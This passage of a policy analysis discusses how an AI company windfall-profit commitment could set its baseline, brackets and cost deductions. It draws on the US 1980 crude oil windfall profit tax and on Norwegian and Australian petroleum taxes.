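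A contract would have to say how to measure world output. The $117 trillion estimate for 2025 converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. Adjusting for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries gives roughly $200 trillion, which would raise the line by about $80 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues used market exchange rates for their examples. That is the natural choice for company profits, because companies also convert their foreign income into dollars at market rates.

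### Company value

A company's market value depends on the profits investors expect, so it includes the value of models, research and know-how that the company's accounts may leave out. A company with no profit history can still have a market value.

If the baseline is market value, a company can owe money while it is making losses, as Anthropic's case shows. At its closing share price on 20 November, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion. If it had promised to pay 1% of its value above $1 trillion each year, it would have owed about $5 billion in cash. It would have had to borrow the money, sell new shares or spend less on its business.

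Paying in shares, as Anthropic and OpenAI chose to do, avoids this. A company can issue shares when it has no cash, and the recipients gain or lose along with the other owners. If the shares later fall by half, so does the value of the gift. A company that had paid in cash would need a refund for the same result.

A company's share price can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. When interest rates fall, investors usually pay more for profits that are many years away, and so for the shares of fast-growing companies. The value of private companies is harder to track because it becomes visible only when they sell shares to investors, perhaps once or twice a year. A value baseline works best when a company's shares trade every day, its value is measured by the average share price over several months, and it makes its payments in shares.

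### Should the baseline rise with prices or with the world economy?

Like the 1980 law, the Whitehouse bill would raise its baseline with inflation. The increases would start in 2027 and follow the cost-of-living measure that adjusts income tax brackets. Sherman's bill has nearly identical wording, but its inflation clause adjusts an amount in a sub-paragraph that the bill doesn't contain, so read literally, the clause would never raise the $75 line. The missing adjustment may not matter for a short tax, but an AI commitment could last for decades.

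World output usually grows faster than prices because it rises with both prices and production. Suppose an AI trigger starts at $120 billion this year and a company earns a profit of $250 billion ten years from now. The table shows how the choice of index changes the company's windfall.

| How the baseline rises | Baseline after ten years | Windfall on a $250 billion profit |
|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | $120 billion | $130 billion |
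| With consumer prices, at 2% a year | $146 billion | $104 billion |
| With world output, at 5% a year | $195 billion | $55 billion |
| With world output, at 10% a year because of AI | $311 billion | Nothing |

The last row shows a problem that hardly arose with oil. Higher oil prices raised general prices, and therefore the base price, but only slightly. If AI doubled the economy's growth rate, an AI company's own success would help raise the threshold its profits must exceed to count as a windfall.

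O'Keefe and his colleagues would accept that result, since $250 billion would be a smaller share of a much richer world. Other people would also be better off on average, so they might need the money less. But if most of the extra output went to the owners of computers and shares, workers who had lost their jobs could be poorer even though the baseline had risen.

Indexing the baseline to consumer prices avoids this loop. If AI made goods and services much cheaper, consumer prices could fall, and the baseline would fall with them. That would be fair, since each dollar of profit would buy more, but the size of the fall would depend on how statisticians measured changes in quality. Zhu notes that the US consumer price index tracks the prices of existing software without the quality adjustment that made such a difference for AI tokens. A change of method could therefore move the baseline without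 any change in the economy. Comparing profit with world output in the same year's dollars needs no price index.

The 1980 law contains a possible compromise. For oil in the $16.55 group, the base price rose 2% a year faster than inflation, whatever happened to the economy. An AI trigger could rise with consumer prices plus 3% a year, which is close to the recent growth of the world economy. With 2% inflation, the $120 billion baseline would reach about $195 billion in ten years, even if AI made the economy grow twice as fast. The company with a $250 billion profit would then still have a windfall of about $55 billion.

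This rule would make the company pay more often in a boom, when it could best afford to. The company would also still pay if the world economy stagnated while its profits kept growing. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the 3% rate years in advance, though a mistake in the rate would move the baseline only slowly.

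## Should an AI windfall commitment have tiers, as the oil tax did?

An AI windfall commitment probably shouldn't have tiers like the oil tax's. Congress had a sound reason for taxing old oil more heavily than new oil, but sorting the oil led to years of disputes, and AI income would be harder to sort. The alternative is brackets, which apply higher rates as a company's total profit grows, regardless of where the profit came from. But they apply the same rate to profit from luck as to profit from a risky investment.

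### Why old oil paid the highest rate

By 1979 the owners of old wells had already paid to drill them, and had decided to produce when they expected no more than the controlled price of about $6 a barrel. Most would have kept pumping at that price, so a rise to $30 would make them much richer but yield little extra oil. Economists call this extra income a rent, a payment above the minimum needed to bring something to market. Even at the 70% rate, a major company kept $17.97 of a $30 barrel, about three times the old ceiling price.

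New oil was different because companies still had to decide whether to look for it. Suppose a barrel of new oil cost $20 to find and produce and sold for $30. The law capped the taxable windfall at 90% of the $10 of net income, or $9. At the 30% rate for new oil, the company owed $2.70 and kept $7.30, some of which had to pay for dry wells. At the 70% rate for old oil, it would have kept only $3.70.

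In 1979, a congressional committee quoted by the Congressional Research Service made this argument and complained that some producers were already using their extra revenue to buy unrelated businesses. The argument also helped defeat a much simpler tax, a flat 10% levy on oil income. Congressional tax staff thought the levy would raise about as much as the House committee's bill, according to Randall Smith's *Applying the Energy Property Concept Under the Windfall Profit Tax* (1982). Treasury Secretary Michael Blumenthal objected that a flat tax would treat old oil the same as oil that someone had invested to find.

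The claim that old oil would flow anyway was a little too simple. Drapkin and Verleger (1981), two former Treasury officials, pointed out in *The Windfall Profit Tax* that the pressure in a reservoir falls as the oil comes out. To keep up output, the owner has to inject water or steam or drill more wells, so each barrel costs more than the last.

Later evidence is mixed. *Hotelling under Pressure* (Anderson, Kellogg and Salant, 2018) found that production from existing wells in Texas did not respond to the oil price, while drilling responded strongly. The Californian wells that Rao studied did respond, with output falling about 3% for every 10% fall in the price producers kept. One possible reason is that much Californian oil is so thick that producers have to heat it, and they can save money by heating less. But that response is still small, so the case for taxing old oil hardest holds up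 fairly well.

### What it cost to sort the oil

A barrel's tier usually depended on the "property" it came from. Congress borrowed the term from the price controls, which defined a property as a right to produce oil under a lease or through ownership of the land. Producers could treat separate reservoirs under one lease as separate properties.

Logan showed in 1980 how much that choice could be worth. In his example, an operator has a lease with two reservoirs, one of which produced no oil in 1978. If the lease counts as one property, all of its oil is in tier 1. If the operator splits it into two properties, the oil from the reservoir with no 1978 production counts as newly discovered and moves to tier 3. For a major company selling at $30 a barrel, the split would cut the tax on that oil from $12.03 a barrel to $4.04.

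Courts had been hearing disputes over the definition of a property since the price controls. In one case that Smith describes, Louisiana's regulators had assigned a well to a lower layer of sand, then discovered it was drawing oil from an upper layer. The federal government said both layers belonged to one property, and in 1978 an appeals court disagreed. The meaning of "produced" was also in dispute. Newly discovered oil had to come from a property that had produced none in 1978, and the Department of Energy ruled that any measurable amount disqualified a property. The negotiators who wrote the tax had said only commercial quantities should count, and a federal court in Oklahoma rejected the department's reading in 1982.

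In 1982 the General Accounting Office (GAO) reported in *Uncertainties About the Definition and Scope of the Property Concept* that staff in IRS district offices did not understand what counted as a property. Examiners did not know that the term referred to the right to produce oil as it had existed in 1972, so they had approved tiers without checking each lease against that year. GAO warned that producers could substantially reduce the tax by creating new properties unless the government fixed the definition at a particular date. The Treasury issued clarifying rules that November, more than two and a half years after the tax took effect.

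Other distinctions depended on who owned the oil. The price controls had given independent producers no special treatment, but the tax gave them lower rates, so Congress had to stop companies from selling wells to independents to get those rates. As Logan read the rules, a small producer that bought a well in January 1980 could lose the lower rates on it if the seller had pumped more than 1,000 barrels a day in late 1979. The buyer therefore had to check the seller's total output as well as the well's. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the tiers created artificial incentives based on a well's age, size and owner.

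Lower rates for some producers also encouraged others to ask for them. The Senate voted to exempt each independent's first 1,000 barrels a day, at an estimated cost of $9.9 billion over ten years. Supporters said independents did most of the new drilling. Opponents replied that extra cash from existing wells would not make the next well more profitable. The final law gave independents lower rates instead of an exemption, but in 1981 Congress exempted their stripper oil. Drapkin and Verleger thought tax relief for stripper wells and royalty owners would do little for production and had more to do with politics than energy. They also observed that it becomes hard to go back to something simple once people have put enough work into refinements and compromises.

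The clearest costs of the tiers were legal disputes, administration and lobbying, and a tiered AI commitment would probably have the same costs.

### Does AI profit have an old-oil part?

Old oil was a good target for the tax because its owners had already made their investments and the price then rose far beyond what they had expected. Some AI income has one of these features, but little of it clearly has both.

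Income from already-trained models looks like the closest match to old oil. If a company spent $10 billion on training last year and earns $15 billion from the model this year, a tax on the $15 billion cannot undo the training. But the company probably trained the model because it expected to earn roughly that much. If it expects to pay a high rate on income from every finished model, it has less reason to train the next one. Congress avoided most of this problem with old oil by choosing a cut-off date that had already passed, so the tax could not discourage anyone from drilling those wells.

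A model's age would also be hard to determine. OpenAI released three versions of its Sol model between September and November 2026. Suppose a commitment took 50% of the profit from models more than a year old and 10% of the profit from newer ones. A company that made $20 billion in profit from an old model could cut its payment from $10 billion to $2 billion by training the model a little more and giving it a new version number. Someone would have to decide how much a model must change before it counts as new, much as the IRS had to decide when a reservoir was a new property.

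A chip shortage could produce something much closer to old oil. Suppose a company signs a contract to rent a million chips for three years at $2 an hour each, and a shortage then pushes the market price to $5. If the chips run all year, the company pays about $26 billion less that year than a rival renting the same number at the new price. The company did nothing to cause the shortage. A particular type of chip is also a standard good, unlike a token, so the contract price could serve as a base price.

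But the company would have overpaid by nearly $9 billion if the market price had fallen to $1, and a fair rule would take account of that risk. The gain may also be hard to see in the accounts. If the company uses the chips for its own models instead of renting them out, the gain appears only as unusually low costs.

Market power is the ability to charge well above cost because customers have nowhere better to go. The oil cartel had this power, and an AI company could gain it if its models were far better than anyone else's. The price cuts of 2026 suggest that no AI company has much market power yet. Taxing the gains from market power separately would require estimating what the company would have charged under competition. Investors also often hope for some market power when they fund a company. Patents, for example, grant inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them to invent.

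### Is it a windfall if investors hoped for it?

Investors would not value a loss-making company like Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion unless they thought very large profits were possible. If those profits arrive, shareholders can reasonably say they expected them and earned them by risking their money.

The economist Thomas Schelling made the general version of this argument to Congress in June 1979. He compared a windfall tax on future discoveries to the way the IRS treats gamblers, taking a share of their winnings but leaving them to bear their losses. He called this "a sure way to discourage risky enterprises". Chamberlain quotes the testimony in *Nobel Laureate Thomas Schelling on Windfall Profit Taxes*, written for the Tax Foundation, a research group critical of such taxes.

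Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $600 million, and otherwise brings in nothing. On average it brings in $120 million, so it is worth trying. If the government takes half of a winner's $500 million profit, the winner keeps $350 million and the average falls to $70 million, which is less than the project costs, so it is no longer worth trying.

The government could repair the tax in this example by refunding half of each loser's $100 million, or by taxing only what a winner brings in above $500 million, the cost of the five projects it takes, on average, to get one success. Either way, the average return is $110 million. Investors who need more than 10% would still stay away, so the threshold should also allow for a normal return. Schelling's argument is therefore strongest against a low baseline that ignores failures, and much weaker against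 a commitment that applies only to enormous profits.

He also wished the government could tax past windfalls without making people expect it to do so again, but he doubted that it could. This is a problem for any tax like the one on old oil, however sensible its tiers. Companies drilling in 1980 could see that Congress had just taxed the owners of older wells, and could expect the same for their new ones.

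People who compare AI to a natural resource start instead by asking who owns the material that AI companies use. In a column for Bloomberg Tax, the lawyer Andrew Leahey argues that AI models extract value from human knowledge, which belongs to everyone. He contrasts them with Windows, which Microsoft did not build from other people's writing, such as Stephen King's collected works. He proposes a tiny tax on each of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The money would go into a fund like Alaska's, which is built on oil revenue and paid residents $1,702 each in 2024.

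The comparison with oil is imperfect, partly because burning oil uses it up, while a book is still available after a model has trained on it. Supporters of the 1980 tax also argued that high profits were not needed to secure the oil supply, because the amount in the ground was fixed. With AI, higher profits do increase supply, because companies build more data centres and train more models.

But Leahey's argument does not require the profit to be a surprise. A landowner collects a royalty on oil whether or not the driller gets rich, and if the public owns part of what goes into AI, it too has a claim from the first dollar. That supports a stake without a trigger, such as the OpenAI Foundation's shares, better than it supports a payment that starts only when profits are huge. Poleg, in *How to Tax AI Profits*, uses the oil comparison without claiming that the public owns the input. He wants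 the United States to celebrate successful companies and put part of the tax revenue from booms into a permanent fund, as Norway does with oil.

Another reply to Schelling applies only to promises made in advance. Suppose a company promises a fifth of any future windfall, and investors see a 5% chance of a $500 billion windfall. The expected cost is 5% of $100 billion, so they will pay about $5 billion less for the company. If the windfall comes, they have no good reason to complain about the payment, because their share price already allowed for it. The people who owned the company when it made the promise bore the cost, and they had agreed to it. Owners of old oil wells had no chance to agree to the 1980 tax in advance.

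Investors can account for a promise only if they know its terms. Buyers of Anthropic's shares at $83 could read about its milestones in the filing but couldn't tell whether the board would issue the full 2% or nothing. Investors could more easily account for the Windfall Function, which fixes its rates and thresholds in advance.

Investors might gain from a windfall commitment if sharing gains helps an AI company avoid a harsher tax later. Drapkin and Verleger similarly suggested that producers could think of the oil tax as an insurance premium, because it made a return to price controls less likely.

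### Tiers or brackets

Tiers set the rate on each dollar of profit by where it came from, while brackets set it by how much profit the company makes. Suppose two AI companies each make $200 billion in profit. The first earned it all from new models that could easily have failed, and the second earned half of it from chip contracts it signed before a shortage. A commitment with a 50% tier for shortage gains would charge the second company $50 billion and the first nothing. The Windfall Function would charge each company about $830 million, or 1% of its profit above $117 billion.

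The tiered rule follows the economic lesson of 1980, that taxing gains from past decisions does little to discourage new ones. But it doesn't address the administrative lesson, that tiers give companies a reason to misclassify their gains. The lucky company would save $500 million for every billion dollars of shortage gains it could relabel as something else, and under a voluntary commitment it would probably do the first sorting itself.

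Brackets make this kind of relabelling pointless, because every dollar counts the same. They also leave fewer categories for companies to lobby over, although a company could still ask for a higher threshold. The drawback is that brackets use size as a rough substitute for luck. Size is a better substitute at very high levels, since few investments need a profit of $1 trillion a year to be worthwhile, and a worse one at low levels, where ordinary large companies start to owe money. Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact, but that such windfalls are hard to capture in today's tax system.

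If a drafter still wanted one tier, the best model would be the oil tax's treatment of heavy oil, which producers could identify by measuring its density. A tier for chip contracts signed before a fixed date, with the gain measured against a published rental price, would be fairly close to that model. But smaller AI companies might soon ask for lower rates like those independent oil producers got, and it would be hard to justify refusing them after allowing one special category.

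### Avoiding a cliff at the threshold

Brackets work well only if each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The table compares a 20% rate applied to all of a company's profit once it passes $100 billion with the same rate applied only to the profit above $100 billion. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Profit | Owed at 20% of all profit | Company keeps | Owed at 20% of profit above $100 billion | Company keeps |
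|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 101 | 20.2 | 80.8 | 0.2 | 100.8 |
| 110 | 22 | 88 | 2 | 108 |
| 125 | 25 | 100 | 5 | 120 |
| 150 | 30 | 120 | 10 | 140 |

With the flat rate, the company ends up $19.2 billion worse off if it earns one more billion, and it has to reach $125 billion to break even. A company heading for $110 billion would keep more if it delayed some sales or brought forward some spending to report $100 billion. With the marginal rate, it keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar.

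The marginal rate also raises less money than the same rate on all profit. To collect $30 billion from a company with a profit of $150 billion, the marginal rate would have to be 60% instead of 20%. A 60% rate looks harsher to shareholders, even though the total payment is the same and the company never loses by earning more.

The oil tax used both marginal tiers and a cliff. An independent producing more than 1,000 barrels a day paid the full rate only on the extra barrels. But the exemption for independents' stripper oil, which began in 1983, covered only properties whose wells averaged no more than ten barrels a day over a year. Above that average, every barrel was taxed. At $30 a barrel and the original base price, an independent with a ten-barrel well would have kept the full $300 a day, while one with an 11-barrel well in tier 1 would have kept about $235. The larger well would have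 had to produce just over 14 barrels a day to match the smaller one. To qualify for the exemption, wells had to have been pumping at the highest feasible rate, which reduced the temptation to slow production.

The Windfall Function applies each rate only to the profit within its bracket, so it has no cliffs, while Anthropic's share-price milestones create small ones. If the share price stays above the first milestone of $124.50 for long enough and the board issues the full 2%, each existing share loses roughly $2.40 in value. That loss matters little to an investor who bought at $83, and managers would find it hard to hold the share price down for months to avoid it.

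## Which costs should be subtracted before a profit counts as a windfall?

Before profit counts as a windfall, a company should be able to subtract everything it spent to earn its income, plus a normal return on that spending. The harder question for AI is when to subtract each cost, because companies spend huge sums on models and chips that produce income for years. Depending on the timing, the hypothetical company used earlier to compare baselines can have a profit of $86 billion or a loss of $15 billion for the same year.

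### Two oil wells with the same windfall

The oil windfall tax mostly ignored costs. Suppose two major companies each sold tier 1 oil for $30 a barrel, and the first spent $5 to produce each barrel and the second $25. Both started with a windfall of $17.19 a barrel and, at the 70% rate, would have owed $12.03. The first would have kept $12.97. The second earned $5 a barrel before the tax, so it would have lost $7.03 on every barrel and probably closed the well.

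The net income limitation prevented this by capping the windfall at 90% of the net income from the barrel. The second company's net income was $5, so its windfall could not exceed $4.50. Its tax fell to $3.15, which left it with $1.85. The cap did not affect the first company, because 90% of its $25 net income was $22.50, more than its $17.19 windfall.

Section 4988(b) of the tax code, in the Act published by the U.S. House of Representatives, limited a barrel's windfall to 90% of its net income. Chung defines the limit the same way in the IRS's statistics, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit also applied it to the windfall in *Landreth v. U.S.* (1992). The tax on a major company's tier 1 oil could therefore be at most 63% of the oil's net income (70% of 90%). The Congressional Research Service mistakenly applies the 90% limit to the tax itself, which would mean the second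 company owed $4.50 and kept 50 cents.

| Cost per barrel | Net income | Tax without a limit | Tax under the law | Tax if the limit had applied to the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $25 | $12.03 | $12.03 | $12.03 |
| $15 | $15 | $12.03 | $9.45 | $12.03 |
| $25 | $5 | $12.03 | $3.15 | $4.50 |

The limit reduced the tax only when a barrel cost more than $10.90 to produce. Each dollar of cost above that cut the tax by 63 cents, so the excise worked like a tax on profit. The House had wanted to cap the windfall at 100% of net income, which would have raised the second company's bill to $3.50. The negotiators chose the Senate's 90%, according to their report, published by the U.S. House of Representatives.

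*Windfall Profit Tax*, an oil tax journal's primer on the limitation, explains that the limitation was meant to keep owners from abandoning high-cost properties early because of the tax. It protected expensive properties better than expensive wells because producers calculated net income per barrel by dividing a property's taxable income for the year by the number of barrels. If a property's oil cost $8 a barrel on average, the limit did not apply, and a major company owed $12.03 even on a barrel from its worst well. If that barrel cost $25, the company was better off leaving it in the ground.

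### What counted as a cost of oil

When producers calculated the limit, they could not deduct the windfall tax itself or the percentage depletion allowance, which did not depend on what they had spent.

Drilling costs caused the largest difficulty. For income tax, a company could immediately deduct labour, fuel and other items with no resale value, which made up much of the cost of a well. For the net income limitation, it had to calculate its income as if it had spread those costs over the barrels it expected to produce.

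Suppose a company spent $10 million drilling a well that would yield a million barrels, and pumped 200,000 of them in the first year. It sold them for $6 million and spent $1 million running the well. If it had deducted the full drilling cost that year, it would have had a loss of $5 million and no windfall to tax. Under the law, it deducted only a fifth of the drilling cost, or $2 million. That left $3 million of net income, or $15 a barrel, and a windfall of $13.50 a barrel. A major company with tier 1 oil would have owed $1.89 million.

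Dry holes were an exception, and companies could deduct their cost at once. A dry hole produces no barrels to spread the cost over.

These rules required records that many producers had never needed to keep. A company that had always used percentage depletion now had to know what it had spent on drilling since it acquired the property. *An operational analysis of the windfall profit tax net income limitation*, an article on the final regulations of October 1981, notes that some of this information was impossible or uneconomical to obtain.

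Congress also had to stop companies from creating costs by selling wells. Suppose an owner had recovered its drilling costs long ago and sold the field for $20 per barrel of oil still underground. The buyer could claim that its oil cost $20 a barrel plus $5 to pump, which would have cut its tax from $12.03 to $3.15. The Senate Finance Committee warned that producers could avoid much of the tax this way. The final law limited a buyer to the drilling costs the seller could have claimed, plus whatever the buyer spent after the sale.

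An AI trigger would need a similar rule. If one company buys another for its models, the price will include the profits the buyer expects those models to earn. Suppose the buyer records the models at $100 billion and writes them off over five years. It would then subtract $20 billion a year from its profits, which would count part of the windfall as a cost.

Large companies also had costs that belonged to no single well. *Shell Oil Co. v. Commissioner*, a 1987 U.S. Tax Court case, concerned Shell's tax for 1980. The IRS wanted another $241.8 million, about a third of what Shell had paid during the year. Shell had borrowed heavily to buy another oil company, Belridge, for about $3.65 billion, and one question was whether $145.6 million of interest was general overhead that could be partly allocated to its oil business. Before 1980, Shell had left overhead above the level of its regional divisions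 out of a similar income tax calculation, in which higher income from a property could allow a larger deduction. Under the windfall tax, lower income from a property reduced the tax. A trigger based on the whole company's profit avoids this kind of dispute because the interest doesn't have to be assigned to a particular product.

### One year at a time

The net income limitation was calculated separately for each year, which could be harsh. The Landreth trust owned a right to share in the profits from oil fields that Amoco ran. From 1981 to 1983 it received no cash, because Amoco charged it for the windfall tax and for operating costs left over from earlier years. The trust argued that it had no income and so owed no windfall tax. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, because producers could count only the current year's costs. The windfall tax had no equivalent of the income tax rule that let companies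 carry losses forward.

Because costs were counted one year at a time, producers could also lower their tax by bunching costs into a single year, as Logan pointed out in 1980. Suppose a tier 1 property had ordinary costs of $5 a barrel and needed repairs equal to $12 for each barrel of a year's output. If a major company split the repairs over two years, its costs were $11 a barrel each year, and the limit saved it about 6 cents a barrel a year. If it did all the repairs in one year, its costs rose to $17 a barrel, its tax fell to $8.19, and it saved $3.84 a barrel. An AI company facing an annual threshold would have the same reason to bring spending forward into its best year.

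Producers also disagreed about when they could use the limit. According to Belal and Clark, many thought in 1980 that they had to wait until the end of the year, so they overpaid. The IRS clarified the rule in October. Corrections that quarter came to $927 million, almost 25% of the tax before adjustments.

The limit mattered more as oil prices fell while the wells' costs did not. According to Chung's *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, 1984*, it reduced the tax by $249 million, or 11%, in the last quarter of 1984. Chung put the reduction a year later at $190 million, or 15%. The last quarter may not be typical, since adjustments were often largest then, and the figures leave out refunds that producers later claimed on their income tax returns.

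### How Norway and Australia allow for a normal return

Norway and Australia subtract costs from the start instead of using them as a limit on the tax. Both leave a normal return untaxed, as Georgia Tech notes. Australia adds that return to a company's deductions, while Norway now gets the same result by letting companies deduct investment immediately.

Norway takes 78% of petroleum profits through the ordinary 22% company tax and a 71.8% special petroleum tax. Companies subtract the ordinary tax from their profit before calculating the special tax, so the special tax takes about 56% of profit. Since 2022 they have deducted investments from income subject to the special tax in the year they make them. If a company has a loss under the special tax, the state pays it the tax value of that loss the following year.

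Suppose a company invests $100 million when the normal return is 10%. If we ignore the ordinary tax, the immediate deduction saves the company $56 million, so it has put in $44 million of its own money. If the project brings in $110 million a year later, the state takes $61.6 million and the company keeps $48.4 million, which is exactly 10% more than it put in. If the project brings in $150 million instead, the company keeps $66 million and the state takes $22.4 million more than in the first case, which is 56% of the $40 million above the normal return. Nobody has to calculate the normal return, because the state has in effect paid for 56% of the project and receives 56% of what it brings in.

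However, the state also shares the cost of wasteful spending. A company that wastes 100 kroner eventually saves 78 kroner across both taxes, so it has less reason to control costs and a strong reason to assign costs from elsewhere to its Norwegian fields. The state's refunds are also largest when companies are investing most. Governments can be tempted to make the deduction too generous. When the oil price collapsed in 2020, Norway's parliament temporarily let companies deduct 124% of what they invested. Projects qualified if companies submitted their plans by the end of 2022, and many did so shortly before the deadline.

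Australia's Petroleum Resource Rent Tax takes 40% of a project's profit. Companies deduct that payment from their income before paying the ordinary 30% company tax, so the combined rate is 58%. Companies carry unused costs forward rather than receiving a refund for losses, and those costs grow each year at a set rate. For most costs, the rate has been the long-term government bond rate plus 5 percentage points. If bonds pay 4%, unused costs of $1 billion become $1.09 billion after a year. A project therefore owes nothing until it has recovered its costs and earned roughly that return.

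The tax a project pays depends heavily on how fast its undeducted costs grow. Until 2019, Australia's tax let many exploration costs grow at 15 percentage points above the bond rate, so they doubled in four years when the bond rate was 4%. While this rule applied, Australia approved a series of large liquefied natural gas projects that spent tens of billions of dollars before selling any gas. In 2023 the government said that none of them had paid the tax and that many would not pay significant amounts until the 2030s.

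Australia limited those projects' deductions to 90% of their revenue, from July 2023 or seven years after production began, whichever came later. The remaining 10% is taxable at 40%, which guarantees the government at least 4% of each project's revenue, and projects can still carry unused costs forward. Congress had also used a 90% limit in 1980, but for the opposite purpose of guaranteeing that an expensive well kept some profit.

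An AI commitment modelled on Norway would be hard to run without a government, because somebody would have to pay the company in a year of heavy losses, and the charities waiting for a windfall would have no money to do so. The Australian method needs only a running account of unused costs. But a company that invests as heavily as the AI labs could go years without paying anything, so a commitment using that method would also need a minimum payment like the one Australia added.

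### How accounts treat models, researchers and chips

The Windfall Function starts from profit before income tax, so it depends on accountants' choices about which costs to subtract and when. American accounting rules require companies to expense most research, so a lab that rents computers for a training run or pays the researchers who design it generally subtracts the whole cost immediately, even if the model earns money for years. Alphabet reported about $61 billion of research and development expense in 2025, compared with $159 billion of profit before tax.

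Under international accounting standards, by contrast, companies expense research but must capitalise development costs once they can show that a project is feasible and likely to pay off. Two labs that trained identical models could therefore report different profits if one used American rules and the other international ones. A commitment meant for companies in several countries would have to specify one treatment for all of them.

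Both systems capitalise the chips a company buys, so the cost reduces profit over several years through depreciation, the yearly charge for wear and ageing. Alphabet spent about $91 billion on property and equipment in 2025, mostly servers and data centres, but its depreciation that year was only about $21 billion. Most of the 2025 spending will reduce its profits in later years.

How quickly a company depreciates its servers depends on how long it expects them to last. In 2023 Alphabet raised its estimate from four years to six, and that change alone cut the year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. Microsoft had made the same change a year earlier. In January 2025 Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, and expected this to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The same month, Amazon shortened its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five, and gave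 the pace of progress in AI as one reason.

The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips are outdated after two or three years, and estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies can reply that older chips still do useful work, such as running smaller models, after they are no longer good enough to train the best ones. Nobody can be sure yet how long the chips stay useful, because companies have owned them in such numbers for only a few years. Depreciating the chips over a shorter life would lower today's profits and delay a windfall payment, so companies bound by a windfall commitment might start to favor Burry's estimate.

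Stock awards are harder to classify. The company gives employees shares instead of cash, and existing owners bear the cost because their share of the company shrinks. Accounting rules treat the shares' value on the day of the award as an expense, usually spread over the years the employee must stay. Some companies publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves this expense out. A windfall trigger should subtract it, since employees would otherwise want more cash.

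The windfall calculation should subtract the accounting cost of employee share awards, not the tax deduction. For tax, a company usually deducts what the shares are worth when the employee finally receives them. Suppose a company awards a share worth $100 and it has risen to $400 by then. The company's accounts record a cost of $100, but its tax return deducts $400. If the share price rose because of a windfall, using the tax figure would make the measured windfall smaller.

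Stock charges can also be bunched into a single quarter. Before its 2012 listing, Facebook had promised employees shares that depended on the company going public or being sold. When the listing met that condition, Facebook charged about $1.3 billion in one quarter and reported a loss. A trigger based only on that quarter would have made Facebook appear to be in trouble.

### Why taxable income would be a poor measure

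American tax rules now let companies deduct even more at once. From 2022 to 2024, companies had to spread the cost of research in the United States over five years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 let them deduct those costs immediately again. It also let them write off the full cost of most equipment, including chips, in the first year if they acquired it after 19 January 2025.

The cost of research abroad still has to be deducted over 15 years. A lab that spends $10 billion on research in San Francisco can deduct all of it this year. If it does the same work in London, it deducts about $330 million in the first year.

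Congress designed these rules to encourage investment, but they make taxable income a poor measure of how well a company is doing. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. He also cites estimates that the effective federal tax rate was 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, against an official rate of 21%. Other tax breaks account for part of the gap. Still, a windfall trigger based on taxable income could count very little profit at companies that report enormous profits in their accounts.

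### The invented company again

The invented company has revenue of $200 billion and a profit of $60 billion. Suppose it calculated that profit by deducting this year's $50 billion training cost in full, as American accounting rules would require. Its training costs were $5 billion four years ago, then $10 billion, $20 billion, $35 billion and now $50 billion. The table shows what happens if it spreads each year's cost over five years instead, and what would happen if its training spending then stayed at $50 billion a year.

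| Year | Spent on training, and charged if expensed | Charged if spread over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| 3 | $20 billion | $7 billion |
| 4 | $35 billion | $14 billion |
| 5 (this year) | $50 billion | $24 billion |
| 6 | $50 billion | $33 billion |
| 7 | $50 billion | $41 billion |
| 8 | $50 billion | $47 billion |
| 9 | $50 billion | $50 billion |

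Spreading training costs over several years instead of expensing them would cut this year's charge from $50 billion to $24 billion and raise the company's profit to $86 billion. The two charges differ because spending is growing, and they would be equal by the ninth year if spending levelled off. If the company stopped training next year, expensing would leave no training cost to subtract, while spreading would still leave $23 billion.

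The number of years over which a company writes off its chips can change its profit just as much. Suppose the company bought $90 billion of chips at the start of the year and planned to use them for six years, so its $60 billion profit is what remains after a $15 billion charge for the chips. If it wrote them off over three years instead, the charge would be $30 billion and the profit would be $45 billion.

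| Training costs | Chips | Profit this year |
|---|---|---|
| Expensed | Over six years | $60 billion |
| Spread over five years | Over six years | $86 billion |
| Expensed | Over three years | $45 billion |
| Spread over five years | Over three years | $71 billion |
| Expensed | All in the first year, as US tax rules allow | Loss of $15 billion |

No cash has moved between any of these rows.

Spreading training costs matches them better with the income they produce, which was the logic of the 1980 drilling rule. But much of a lab's research goes into experiments and models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to such work rather than to the final training runs of released models. Those experiments look like dry holes. If 60% of the invented company's training costs each year went into failures that it could deduct at once, this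 year's charge would be $39.6 billion, and its profit would be $70.4 billion instead of $86 billion.

A company could then lower its profit by calling more of its experiments failures. Spreading the cost of all research, including failures, over the same period would be easier, since no lab produces a good model without bad ones. Oil companies have this choice in their ordinary accounts. Some expense dry holes, and others capitalise the whole search for oil, on the view that dry holes are part of the cost of finding it.

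### Making the timing matter less

The write-off period matters much less if the company can also subtract a normal return on the amount it has not yet written off. The table shows the yearly deductions for $90 billion of chips with a 10% return.

| Year | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $39.0 billion | $24.0 billion |
| 2 | $36.0 billion | $22.5 billion |
| 3 | $33.0 billion | $21.0 billion |
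| 4 | None | $19.5 billion |
| 5 | None | $18.0 billion |
| 6 | None | $16.5 billion |
| Total | $108.0 billion | $121.5 billion |

The six-year schedule gives larger deductions in total, but the company waits longer for them. Discounted at 10% a year to the date of purchase, both sets of deductions are worth exactly $90 billion. Deducting the whole $90 billion on the first day is worth the same, so Norway's method also allows for a normal return.

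If the company expenses $50 billion of training this year, it must not also claim a 10% return on that $50 billion, because that would count the same money twice. If it spreads its training costs over time instead, it should add the part it has not yet written off, $71 billion at the end of this year, to its capital. The invented company would then have $371 billion of capital, and a normal return would be $37.1 billion. Its windfall would be $48.9 billion, compared with $30 billion when it expensed its training.

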